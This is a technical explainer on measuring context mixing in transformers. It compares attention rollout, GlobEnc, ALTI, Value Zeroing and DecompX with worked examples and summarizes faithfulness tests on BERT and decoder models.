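# Comparing measures of context mixing in transformers: attention rollout, GlobEnc, ALTI, Value Zeroing and DecompX

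## What context mixing is and how attention rollout measures it

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and revises those vectors layer by layer. At the input, a token's vector depends only on the token itself and its position. In later layers, it also takes in information from other tokens in the input, a process called context mixing. For example, to choose between "is" and "are" after "the key to the cabinets", a model has to use the fact that "key" is singular, so that information has to reach the position where the model predicts the verb.

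Researchers measure context mixing to find out which words a model draws on. Attention weights proved a poor guide, although they are the most convenient measure because the model already computes them. Researchers proposed attention rollout as a replacement in 2020, followed by GlobEnc and ALTI in 2022 and Value Zeroing and DecompX in 2023. Most tests of these methods used encoders such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Every token in an encoder can draw on every other token, while a token in a decoder, the design behind today's chatbots, can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

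### Inside an encoder layer

BERT-base, the version most studies use, has twelve layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

The attention block multiplies every incoming vector x_i by three trained matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key, after scaling, gives a raw match score. A softmax function then turns the scores for token i into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the attention weights α_ij. BERT-base does this twelve times in parallel in each layer, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. A head's output for token i is a weighted sum:

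y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here W_V and b_V produce the value vector, and W_O maps it back to the model's full width. The block sums the heads' outputs. A residual connection then adds the original x_i to the total, so that the token keeps its earlier representation. Layer normalization rescales the result. The feed-forward network then applies two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, followed by its own residual connection and layer normalization.

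Every input to BERT starts with the token [CLS], and for a task such as sentiment analysis, the classification head uses only the last layer's vector for [CLS]. To predict a hidden word, BERT uses the vector at the [MASK] token that replaces it. To study a prediction, one therefore usually needs only one row of scores, the contributions of all tokens to [CLS] or [MASK].

The weighted sum also shows why attention weights mislead. Token j adds the vector α_ij f(x_j) to token i, and the length of that vector depends on both the weight α_ij and the length of the transformed vector f(x_j). A weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this mismatch in BERT-base. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the separator token [SEP]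 received very large weights, but its transformed vectors were short where the weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between the two. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Attention to [SEP] thus appears to be largely a way of adding almost nothing, yet an attention map shows [SEP] as one of the most important tokens in the sentence.

### What a score can be a score of

A local score, such as an attention weight, measures how much each token contributes to another within a single layer. A global score measures how much each input token contributes to a representation or a prediction after all layers. The difference matters because by layer 8 the vector at the position of "key" also contains information from other tokens, so a large local score for that position does not show that the word itself mattered.

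Scores can also be judged on two separate properties, faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will find the highlighted content words sensible, and will make better decisions with the system because sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers. But the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement.

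### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a way to get from local attention weights to global scores. The method has three steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix A, whose row i holds token i's weights on every token.
2. Account for the residual connection by replacing A with A' = 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. Each token now gets half of its new representation from itself and half through attention.
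3. Multiply the matrices of successive layers, with the last layer on the left: R = A'_L ⋯ A'_2 A'_1.

Row i of R holds the global scores for token i, which sum to one. The multiplication is equivalent to taking every path from an input token up through the layers, multiplying the shares along each path, and adding the products.

For example, a two-layer model given two tokens might have attention matrices A1 = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.2, 0.8]] and A2 = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.5, 0.5]]. Step 2 turns them into A1' = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.1, 0.9]] and A2' = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.25, 0.75]]. The first token's input reaches its final representation by two paths. One stays at the first token through both layers and contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The other passes through the second token and contributes 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The first token's score for itself is therefore 49%, and its score for the other token is 51%. The top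 layer's attention weights alone would give 20% and 80%.

Rollout needs only attention weights, which made it easy to adopt. In the paper that introduced it, rollout agreed better than raw attention with the effect of removing words. But it ignores value vectors, so a large attention weight on [SEP] counts in full even when that token's value vector is near zero. It also leaves out layer normalization and the feed-forward network, and it sets the residual share to one half in every layer of every model.

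### Is the residual share one half?

The result of the worked example depends on the assumption that attention supplies half of each new representation. If it supplied a fifth, the first token's scores would be 76% for itself and 24% for the other token, reversing their ranking.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the share instead of assuming it. Their method decomposes the output of the attention block into a sum of vectors, one for each token it came from, plus a constant. Attention is already such a sum, and the residual connection adds x_i to token i's own part. Layer normalization can be applied to each part separately, by subtracting the part's own mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole vector, which is a known number once the model has processed the input.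 The parts still add up exactly to the output. The decomposition does not cover the feed-forward network.

Kobayashi and colleagues then group the parts. The context vector is the sum of everything that came from other tokens. The preserved vector is everything that came from token i itself, through the residual connection or through its attention to itself. The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

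r_i = ‖context‖ / (‖context‖ + ‖preserved‖)

The table gives the mean ratio on Wikipedia text, as the calculation takes in more of the attention block.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and a residual share of one half (rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
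| Vector lengths and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same with layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout's assumption overstates the mixing in a typical layer by a factor of about two and a half. The attention block tends to shrink the vectors that pass through it and gives much of its weight to vectors that are already short, and layer normalization then further increases the residual's share. No single constant would correct the formula, because the amount of mixing varies by model and by token. Mean mixing was 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large. In BERT-base's middle and later layers, it was higher for [MASK] (19 to 30%) than for tokens overall (15 to 20%), as one would expect where the model has to infer a missing word from its surroundings.

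The authors took the low ratios to mean that attention affects BERT's representations less than people had thought. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, which introduced Value Zeroing, object that from the second layer on, the vector in the residual connection is the output of earlier layers and already contains context. Counting all of it as "preserved" makes the model appear to do almost no mixing.

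The objection is sound as a point about interpretation, because small amounts of mixing per layer add up. As a rough estimate, if we treat the ratio as a share and a token keeps 81.2% of itself in each of twelve layers, only about 8% of the final vector has stayed at that position throughout. But the objection does not justify rollout's constant. Rollout already accounts for earlier mixing by multiplying the layers, so each step should use only the local balance between residual and attention. With rollout's own mixing figure of 48.6% per layer, the same arithmetic leaves about 0.03%.

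### What repeated multiplication does to the scores

Every multiplication by A' averages the rows of the matrix below it, which makes them more alike. In the two-token example, the rows of the first layer's matrix are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.9). After the second layer they are roughly (0.49, 0.51) and (0.26, 0.74), so the gap between their first entries shrinks from 0.65 to 0.23.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, studied this effect with the Dobrushin coefficient, a standard tool from Markov chain theory. The coefficient equals half the summed absolute difference between the two most dissimilar rows of a matrix, so it is 1 if those rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. They trained transformers to predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, each with its own token. The coefficient of the rollout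 matrix, averaged over the test data, was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while predictive accuracy hardly changed. In the deepest models, rollout therefore gives every token practically the same weights over the input tokens, though these weights can still favour some inputs over others.

Much of this comes from the formula. If all attention rows in a layer were identical, only the 0.5I term would distinguish the tokens, and the coefficient would halve with each layer. Halving it twenty times gives about 0.00000095, close to what Biccari and colleagues measured. With a residual share of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same conditions would leave about 0.012, roughly ten thousand times more.

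The representations themselves need not converge in this way. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, computed the coefficient for DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image encoder, and got 0.0022 for the average over 512 images. DINOv2 performs well on tasks such as labelling each pixel and estimating depth, which it could not do if it mixed its image patches so thoroughly that they became interchangeable. Rola treats the result as a warning about rollout, not a discovery about DINOv2. Neither case involves text, and the number of layers matters. The 12-layer DINOv2-B had a coefficient of 0.075, so some differences between tokens may well survive in a model with as few layers as BERT-base.

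### Decoders

In a decoder, the rows converge on the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share that reaches it, while every later token passes some of its share backwards at each layer. If the second token always divides its attention equally between itself and the first, it keeps 75% of its share per layer under rollout. After twelve layers, the first token holds 97% of the score, whatever the two words are. Abnar and Zuidema, who had tested only encoders, warned of this bias and advised users to correct for the number of tokens each position can see.

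Later work confirmed the warning. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that in an attention-only decoder with bounded weights, the first token's cumulative score approaches 100% as depth grows. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to models with residual connections and found that the score still approaches 100% if attention's share is fixed at any value, including one half. Later tokens keep part of the score only if attention's share shrinks fast enough with depth that the sum of the shares over all layers stays finite.

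They also tested the constant directly on ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They computed three versions of rollout that differed only in the residual share and compared each with the average influence of each position on the next-word prediction, which they measured with gradients. The distance between the two profiles, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the largest possible mismatch, averaged 0.62 with no residual, 0.60 with a share of one half and 0.09 with shares measured in each layer. Including the residual at one half was therefore barely better than leaving it out. The best version, which was their own, also used modified attention matrices and predicted an average profile over many texts, so its result does not show that rollout with better shares would pick out the right words in a given sentence.

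### Gradient methods

The main rivals to these scores start from the output. Let S be an output score, such as the model's score for the class "positive", and let e_i be the input vector of token i, with components e_ik. The derivative ∂S/∂e_ik is the rate at which S changes as that component changes. Gradient×input multiplies each component by its derivative and adds up the products:

GI_i = Σ_k e_ik · ∂S/∂e_ik

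Some researchers take the length of the vector of products instead of the sum, which discards the sign.

A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. If S rises with some feature and then levels off, the derivative on the plateau is zero and the feature gets no credit. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with this by choosing a neutral baseline input b, often all zeros, and averaging the derivative along the straight line from b to the real input e:

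IG_i = Σ_k (e_ik − b_ik) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂e_ik (b + t(e − b)) dt

The scores of all tokens then add up to S at the real input minus S at the baseline. For the function S = min(x, 1) at x = 2, gradient×input gives 0, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1, the full change in S.

These methods measure a token's effect on an output score, whereas rollout and other context-mixing scores measure how much of a representation comes from each token. The two can disagree completely even when both are correct. Suppose the final [CLS] vector is the sum of (3, 0) from token A and (0, 0.5) from token B, and the classification head multiplies the second coordinate by 4 and ignores the first. Measured by vector length, A makes up 86% of the representation, but it adds nothing to the class score, while B adds 2.

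Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) make the same distinction in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, arguing that rollout shows how a model routes information internally, not how much a token influences the final prediction. In the age-prediction models of Biccari and colleagues, rollout and a method related to integrated gradients shared, on average, between half and three quarters of their six top-ranked variables, depending on the model's depth, but the correlation between their rankings of all 72 variables was close to zero.

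## How GlobEnc, ALTI, Value Zeroing and DecompX compute their scores

Like attention rollout, GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing compute one score matrix per layer and multiply the matrices together, but they replace the attention weights with other local scores. DecompX carries vectors through the whole model instead of multiplying score matrices.

GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX build on the decomposition by Kobayashi and colleagues, which expresses the attention block's output for token i as a sum of vectors, one from each token j, plus a constant. Below, t_ij is the vector from token j. It includes the effect of the first layer normalization, and t_ii also includes the residual connection.

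### GlobEnc

The decomposition by Kobayashi and colleagues stops after the first of a layer's two normalizations. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, passed each part through the second as well:

u_ij = γ ⊙ (t_ij − m(t_ij)) / s_i

Here m(t_ij) is the mean of t_ij's components, γ is the normalization's trained scaling vector, ⊙ multiplies component by component, and s_i is the standard deviation of the full input vector to the normalization for token i. The local score is the length (L2 norm) of u_ij, and multiplying the layers' score matrices gives the global scores. GlobEnc does not need rollout's constant of one half, because t_ii already contains the actual residual.

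GlobEnc omits the direct effect of the feed-forward network, although its paper's full title refers to "the Whole Encoder Layer". This effect is hard to divide among tokens because of the network's activation function, the non-linear function between its two linear maps. For example, a simple activation function called ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to its input, ReLU gives 3 and 0 for the separate contributions but 2 for their sum, so the separate results do not add up to the actual output.

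The network still affects the scores indirectly through s_i, because the model computes that standard deviation after adding the network's output. But s_i is the same for every j, so it cannot change which tokens score highest for token i within a layer.

Leaving out the feed-forward network matters even though the network processes each token separately. It adds no information from other tokens, but it can change how much each token already mixed into a representation contributes, for instance by amplifying a direction that came mostly from one of them. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* criticizes both GlobEnc and ALTI for this omission. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) later extended the length-based analysis to the feed-forward network with its residual connection and normalization.

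GlobEnc also works only if it includes both normalizations. A few components of BERT's vectors have outlier scaling weights, and Modarressi and colleagues found that components with an unusually large weight in one normalization tend to have an unusually small weight in the other. They suspect that the effects partly cancel out. An analysis that stops after the first normalization would then exaggerate some components, and in their tests it did worse than one without any normalization.

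### ALTI

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two reasons not to use vector length as a score. The first is that length ignores direction. They note that the vectors of different tokens in a transformer tend to point in roughly the same direction, though less so in BERT. They also note that the vectors t_ij are more spread out, especially in early layers, so a long t_ij may point away from the output it contributes to.

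The second reason is that the L2 norm squares each component, which gives outliers too much weight. In a vector with one component of 10 and a hundred components of 1, the outlier accounts for half of the sum of squares but only 9% of the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values.

Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), uses the L1 norm to measure how close each t_ij comes to the attention block's output y_i:

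d_ij = ‖y_i − t_ij‖₁

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ik)

A vector of zeros lies at distance ‖y_i‖₁ from the output and gets a score of zero. The max function also gives zero to every vector that lies further away. Dividing each score by its row's total makes the row sum to one, and rollout then combines the scores across layers.

Clipping at zero gives a token that pulls the output away from its final value the same score as a token that contributes nothing. The formula also penalizes overshooting. If t_ij is twice y_i, it points in the same direction as y_i but still gets zero. That can happen only when the other terms in the sum cancel the excess, so it should be rare for context tokens, whose contributions in BERT are usually small next to the residual.

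ALTI covers less of the layer than GlobEnc because it stops at the attention block. Ferrando and colleagues tried adding the second layer normalization and found it made a negligible difference. This contrast with GlobEnc is surprising, but ALTI's use of the L1 norm may explain it, since outlier components have less influence on L1 distances.

ALTI also ignores the classification head, a limitation stated in the paper, so it gives the same scores for every class, such as "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment model.

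Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, addressed this problem for decoders with ALTI-Logit. A logit is a model's raw score for a class or word, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a decoder, every block adds its output to the residual connection, so the logit of the next word is a sum with one term per block. Each attention term is itself a sum of the amounts added by the vector at each position. Because those vectors already mix information from several input tokens, ALTI-Logit uses ALTI's scores for the layers below to divide each amount among the tokens.

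In the paper's example, two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to a word's logit. One input token makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Repeating the calculation for a wrong alternative, such as "have" instead of "has", and subtracting the result shows which tokens contributed more to the right word's logit than to the wrong one's.

ALTI-Logit still does not trace the feed-forward networks' contributions back to input tokens. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that these contributions remain a separate part of the logit. They adapted ALTI-Logit to the Llama family of decoders but not to BERT, because BERT normalizes after each block instead of before it and the method would have needed a substantial redesign. ALTI-Logit is therefore not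 a ready replacement for ALTI on BERT classifiers.

### Value Zeroing

Value Zeroing includes the feed-forward network without having to decompose it. The method removes one token's contribution, runs the rest of the layer again and measures how much the output changes:

1. Run the model normally and keep each layer's inputs, attention weights and outputs. Call the layer's output for token i o_i.
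2. In one layer, set token j's value vector to zero in every head and recompute the rest of the layer. Call the new output for token i o_i(−j).
3. Take the cosine distance between the two outputs as the local score: C_ij = 1 − cos(o_i, o_i(−j)). This is 0 if the outputs point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.
4. Repeat this for every token and layer, and scale each row to sum to one. For global scores, combine the layers with rollout.

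The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do not change. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that deleting the token's whole vector would also change its query and key. That would change the attention weights, and the result would no longer describe how the model mixed context in the original sentence.

The choice of cosine distance appears to matter little. Euclidean distance, cosine distance corrected for outlier components, and a rank-based measure all produced the same pattern. According to the paper, this is because Value Zeroing compares each token's vector with an altered version of itself, not with other tokens' vectors.

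Removing one token at a time can still underestimate tokens that make similar contributions. If two tokens each contribute (2, 0) and nothing else contributes, removing either one changes the output from (4, 0) to (2, 0). The output's direction stays the same, so both tokens score zero even though together they supply the entire output.

Value Zeroing is also slower than the other methods. For a 50-token sentence in BERT-base, it recomputes each of the 12 layers 50 times, once per token, which is about as much work as running the whole model 50 times.

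Zeroing token i's own value vector leaves its residual connection in place, so C_ii measures only what the token contributes by attending to itself. That is reasonable for comparing context tokens within a layer, but computing global scores with rollout also requires accounting for how much of each token's vector the residual connection preserves. Without an added residual term, the product of the matrices will overstate mixing.

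### DecompX

Rollout has a more basic problem that better local scores cannot fix. It treats each vector as a weighted average of the vectors in the layer below, which reduces every contribution to a single number. Suppose tokens A and B contribute (3, 0) and (0, 1) to an intermediate vector, and the next layer's value matrices use only the second coordinate. Everything that attention then moves to other positions comes from B, but rollout with vector lengths as local scores attributes 75% of it to A.

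Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, call rollout the most important weakness of earlier methods, including their own GlobEnc. DecompX keeps the vectors. At every layer l, it writes token i's representation as a sum with one part for each input token k:

x_i^l = Σ_k x_{i←k}^l

At the input, each token's representation has only one part, its own. In each later layer, attention moves the parts between positions:

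z_{i←k} = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h x_{j←k} W^h

Here h indexes the heads, and W^h combines the head's value and output matrices. If information from "key" moves to another position in layer 3, it stays in the part that belongs to "key" from layer 4 on. The residual connection adds the old parts to the new ones, and layer normalization applies to each part as in the decomposition by Kobayashi and colleagues.

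#### The activation function

For the feed-forward network, DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin. For each unit in the network, the line's slope is the unit's actual output divided by its actual input:

θ = f(ζ) / ζ

DecompX then multiplies each token's share of the input ζ by θ. In the ReLU example, the contributions of 3 and −1 add up to an input of 2, for which ReLU outputs 2. The slope θ is therefore 1, so the tokens get 3 and −1, which add up to the correct output.

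The shares always add up to the output, but other ways of splitting it would also achieve this. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) uses the tangent to the activation function, where DecompX uses a line through the origin. For example, BERT's activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU, turns an input of 1 into about 0.84. DecompX's line then has a slope of 0.84 and assigns the whole output to tokens. The tangent has a slope of 1.08 and an intercept of −0.24, which goes into a separate vector for biases that belongs to no token, but it describes the effect of small changes more accurately.

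Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed DePass for large decoders. It carries vectors through the model in much the same way but uses a softmax to divide each unit's output among the tokens. In the ReLU example, the tokens that contributed 3 and −1 would get 98% and 2% of the output, or 1.96 and 0.04. The second token gets a small positive share even though it pushed the unit's output down.

Both DecompX and DePass miss some cases of suppression. If one token contributes 2 to a ReLU unit's input and another contributes −3, the unit outputs zero and both methods assign zero to both tokens, even though the output would have been 2 without the second token. GELU does not cut off as sharply, so in BERT DecompX would shrink both shares instead of removing them.

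#### Biases and the classification head

A transformer's layers also add bias vectors, which are the same for every input. GlobEnc and ALTI ignore at least some of them. DecompX divides each bias b among the tokens so that the scores add up to the model's output. Token k's share depends on the dot product of the bias with that token's part z_k:

ω_k = |b · z_k| / Σ_m |b · z_m|

For example, with parts (5, 1) and (−1, 1) and a bias of (0.6, 0), the dot products are 3 and −0.6. The first token gets five sixths of the bias and the second gets one sixth, although the second part points away from the bias. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule so that long vectors that align with the bias would get most of it and empty padding tokens would get none. They acknowledge other rules are possible and say preliminary results supported this one.

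After the last layer, DecompX passes the parts of the [CLS] vector through the classification head, treating the activation function and biases there in the same way. Each token gets a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit. A token can therefore count for the class "positive" and against the class "negative", which GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing scores cannot show.

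The computation needs no gradients or repeated runs, but it uses more memory. For a 50-token input, each position holds 50 vectors instead of one, for a total of 2,500.

### One example under all four methods

The differences appear even in a small example where two context tokens contribute (5, 1) and (−1, 1) to an output of (4, 2), with no residual connection, normalization, bias or feed-forward network.

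| Method | Calculation | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector length, as in GlobEnc | Lengths of 5.10 and 1.41 | 78% | 22% |
| ALTI | 6 − 2 = 4 and 6 − 6 = 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Value Zeroing | Cosine distances of 1.32 and 0.04 | 97% | 3% |
| DecompX, with a head that uses only the second coordinate | Second coordinates of the two vectors | 1 | 1 |

The second token's vector is long enough that GlobEnc's measure gives it more than a fifth of the total. But the vector is as far from the output as a vector of zeros would be, so ALTI gives it a score of zero. Removing it turns the output only slightly, from (4, 2) to (5, 1), so its Value Zeroing score is low. Removing the first token leaves (−1, 1), which points in a very different direction.

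For DecompX, the result depends on the head. If the head uses only the second coordinate, the tokens contribute equally to a logit of 2. If it uses only the first, they contribute 5 and −1 to a logit of 4.

These results are all valid because the methods measure different things. GlobEnc measures the size of a contribution, ALTI its closeness to the result, Value Zeroing the change in the result's direction when the contribution is missing, and DecompX its effect on a particular class score. Only DecompX's scores are suited to explaining why a classifier chose one label over another. Studying how a layer builds its representations doesn't require a class score, and the choice among the other three methods depends on what one means by a contribution.

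### The limit of fixed attention

Like attention rollout, all four methods are limited because they take the attention weights as given. A token can affect an output through its value vector and by changing how much attention goes to other tokens, but the methods do not count the second effect.

A token's score can differ greatly from the effect of removing it, as the separator token [SEP] shows. Suppose a token gives 80% of its attention to [SEP], whose value vector is zero, and 20% to a word whose value vector has length 10. Attention then adds a vector of length 2. Without [SEP], softmax would give the word all the attention, and the added vector would have length 10. [SEP] therefore cuts the word's contribution by four fifths, but GlobEnc, ALTI, Value Zeroing and DecompX all give [SEP] a score of zero.

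The same thing can happen across layers. Information from one word may change another token's query, and so determine where that token attends in the next layer. DecompX counts what the first word's own vector adds to the output, but it credits the information that the token gathers through its changed query entirely to the tokens that supplied it.

Holding attention fixed is partly a deliberate choice, because it keeps the analysis tied to the attention pattern the model used and makes an exact sum possible. Hong and colleagues present it as an advantage of DePass because it removes second-order effects. Arras and colleagues describe it as one of several simplifications that decomposition methods make to turn parts of the model into linear functions. Another is to treat the standard deviation in layer normalization as a constant, which GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX do, while Value Zeroing recomputes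 it.

Some methods, such as AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024), do follow influence through the attention weights. AttnLRP works backwards from the logit, dividing it among the units of each layer in turn. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP assigns half of the product's share to each and passes the weight's half back to the queries and keys. This credits tokens for their effect on the attention weights, but the equal split is a convention, much like DecompX's rule for biases.

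Gradient methods need no such rule, because the derivative of the output already includes the effect of changes in attention. But an ordinary gradient does not divide the logit itself among the tokens.

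## Do the scores reflect what the model does?

Researchers can't directly observe which words a model used, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They either compare a method's scores with gradient scores, or change the tokens that the method ranks highly and measure how much the prediction changes. Most of the evidence on BERT comes from papers that introduced one of the competing methods, and in each paper the new method did best. Huang and Chan (2026) tested Value Zeroing and their own method on larger decoders in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

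The table gives the main results. SST-2 is a set of movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and MNLI is a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Higher numbers are better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Tester | Model and data | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with gradient×input | Modarressi and colleagues, 2022 | BERT, SST-2 | GlobEnc 0.77; attention rollout −0.24 |
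| Rank correlation with the effect of replacing one token (pre-trained / fine-tuned model) | *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* | BERT, grammatical agreement | Value Zeroing 0.26 / 0.31; ALTI 0.17 / 0.19; GlobEnc −0.01 / −0.09; attention rollout −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Fall in probability after removing top tokens (comprehensiveness) | Ferrando and colleagues | BERT, SST-2 | ALTI 0.317; integrated gradients 0.223; GlobEnc 0.174; attention rollout 0.074 |
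| Fall in probability after masking top tokens (AOPC) | Modarressi and colleagues, 2023 | BERT, SST-2 | DecompX 0.627; ALTI 0.416; integrated gradients 0.340; GlobEnc 0.307 |
| The same | The same | BERT, MNLI | DecompX 0.703; integrated gradients 0.579; ALTI 0.515; GlobEnc 0.498 |
| Corrected soft sufficiency | Huang and Chan | Llama 3.1 8B, five datasets | Integrated gradients 0.504; Value Zeroing 0.495; random scores 0.427 |
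| Corrected soft comprehensiveness | Huang and Chan | Llama 3.1 8B, five datasets | Integrated gradients 0.864; random scores 0.779; Value Zeroing 0.766 |

### Agreement with gradient scores

To evaluate GlobEnc, Modarressi and colleagues assumed that gradient×input shows which tokens matter. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, MNLI and HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. For each validation example, they ranked the tokens by gradient×input and by each method's global scores for [CLS], then correlated the two rankings.

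GlobEnc averaged 0.77 on SST-2, 0.78 on MNLI and 0.72 on HateXplain, while attention rollout got −0.24, −0.05 and 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema had reported 0.14 for rollout on SST-2, using a smaller model and a different gradient score.

Most of GlobEnc's advantage over rollout on SST-2 comes from value vectors and the residual connection, judging by tests of intermediate versions. Keeping the attention weights but replacing rollout's constant residual share with measured shares raised the correlation from −0.24 to 0.19. Vector lengths gave 0.48 with the constant share and 0.73 with the actual residual.

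The test's weakness is that it uses a rival method, gradient×input, as the standard. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that gradient methods make a poor standard because they often give conflicting scores. Later results support this objection. When Modarressi and colleagues masked the top-scored tokens on SST-2, GlobEnc and gradient×input did almost equally well, at 0.307 and 0.310, while ALTI reached 0.416. A method that matched gradient×input perfectly would still have scored well below ALTI.

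### The dispute over layer normalization

The same experiment shows how much GlobEnc depends on including both layer normalizations. With only vector lengths and the residual connection, the correlation on SST-2 was 0.73. Adding the first normalization lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second as well raised it to 0.77. Modarressi and colleagues also compared scores from single layers, without rollout, to a gradient-based measure on 256 sentences. The version with only the first normalization again agreed much less, so rollout alone did not cause the drop.

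The second normalization's negligible effect on ALTI does not contradict this, because ALTI does not use vector lengths. In the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, including the second normalization also improved scores based on vector lengths for BERT, where comprehensiveness on SST-2 rose from 0.134 with only the first normalization to 0.174 with both. But the effect was much smaller than in the gradient comparison, and for RoBERTa comprehensiveness fell slightly, from 0.168 to 0.161.

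ALTI's use of the L1 norm explains little of the difference. With the L2 norm and only the first normalization, ALTI reached 0.300 on BERT, close to its usual 0.317 and more than twice the score for vector lengths. Measuring a vector's closeness to the output rather than its length seems to matter far more than the choice of norm.

### Replacing one token at a time

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compared global scores with blank-out scores. A token's blank-out score is how much the correct answer's probability falls when an unknown-word symbol replaces that token. In each of 2,138 test sentences, BERT had to choose between two forms of a hidden word, and one other word determined the right choice. For example, in "The pictures of some hat were scaring Marcus", BERT had to choose "were" over "is". Replacing "pictures" lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99.

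Value Zeroing had the highest correlation with these scores, 0.26 on pre-trained BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning. ALTI came next among the global methods compared here, while GlobEnc did no better than random scores. Attention weights multiplied by vector lengths, without the residual connection, had correlations of 0.19 and 0.14. Adding the actual residual lowered these to 0.03 and −0.05, although the same change had raised agreement with gradients from 0.44 to 0.73, so whether including the residual connection improves the scores depends on the test.

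The correlations are low partly because of the test's design. If only one word affects the answer, how the other words are ranked is mostly noise, but a rank correlation includes them all. In a ten-token sentence, a method that always ranked the decisive word first and the other nine at random would have an average correlation of only 0.27. So Value Zeroing could be finding the right word more reliably than its correlation suggests.

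Modarressi and colleagues object that removing one token at a time misses interactions. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either "great" or "amusing" may leave the sentiment unchanged, so both words may get low blank-out scores. This is a serious problem for sentiment analysis, but less so for the agreement sentences, where one word determines the answer. A greater concern with the agreement sentences is that Value Zeroing also removes one token at a time, so the test may favour it.

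Value Zeroing's global scores did poorly when Modarressi and colleagues masked the top-scored tokens in RoBERTa classifiers for SST-2 and MNLI. They acknowledge that the set-up may have contributed, because they used fine-tuned classifiers while the original test had models fill in a hidden word. The BERT-era evidence for Value Zeroing's global scores is therefore limited to grammatical agreement.

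### Removing many tokens

Removing several tokens together handles cases like "great and amusing", where either word alone may be enough to support the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues removed up to half of each text, starting with the highest-scored tokens, and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. They also measured sufficiency, which is how far that probability falls when the model is given only the highest-scored tokens, so lower is better. On SST-2, sufficiency was 0.044 for ALTI, 0.084 for integrated gradients, 0.125 for GlobEnc and 0.270 for rollout.

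ALTI also had the best comprehensiveness on two sets of longer reviews and a subject-verb agreement task, and on SST-2 with RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Its scores were more consistent than gradient scores across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. But consistency is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a method that ignored the model and always scored the longest words highest would be perfectly consistent.

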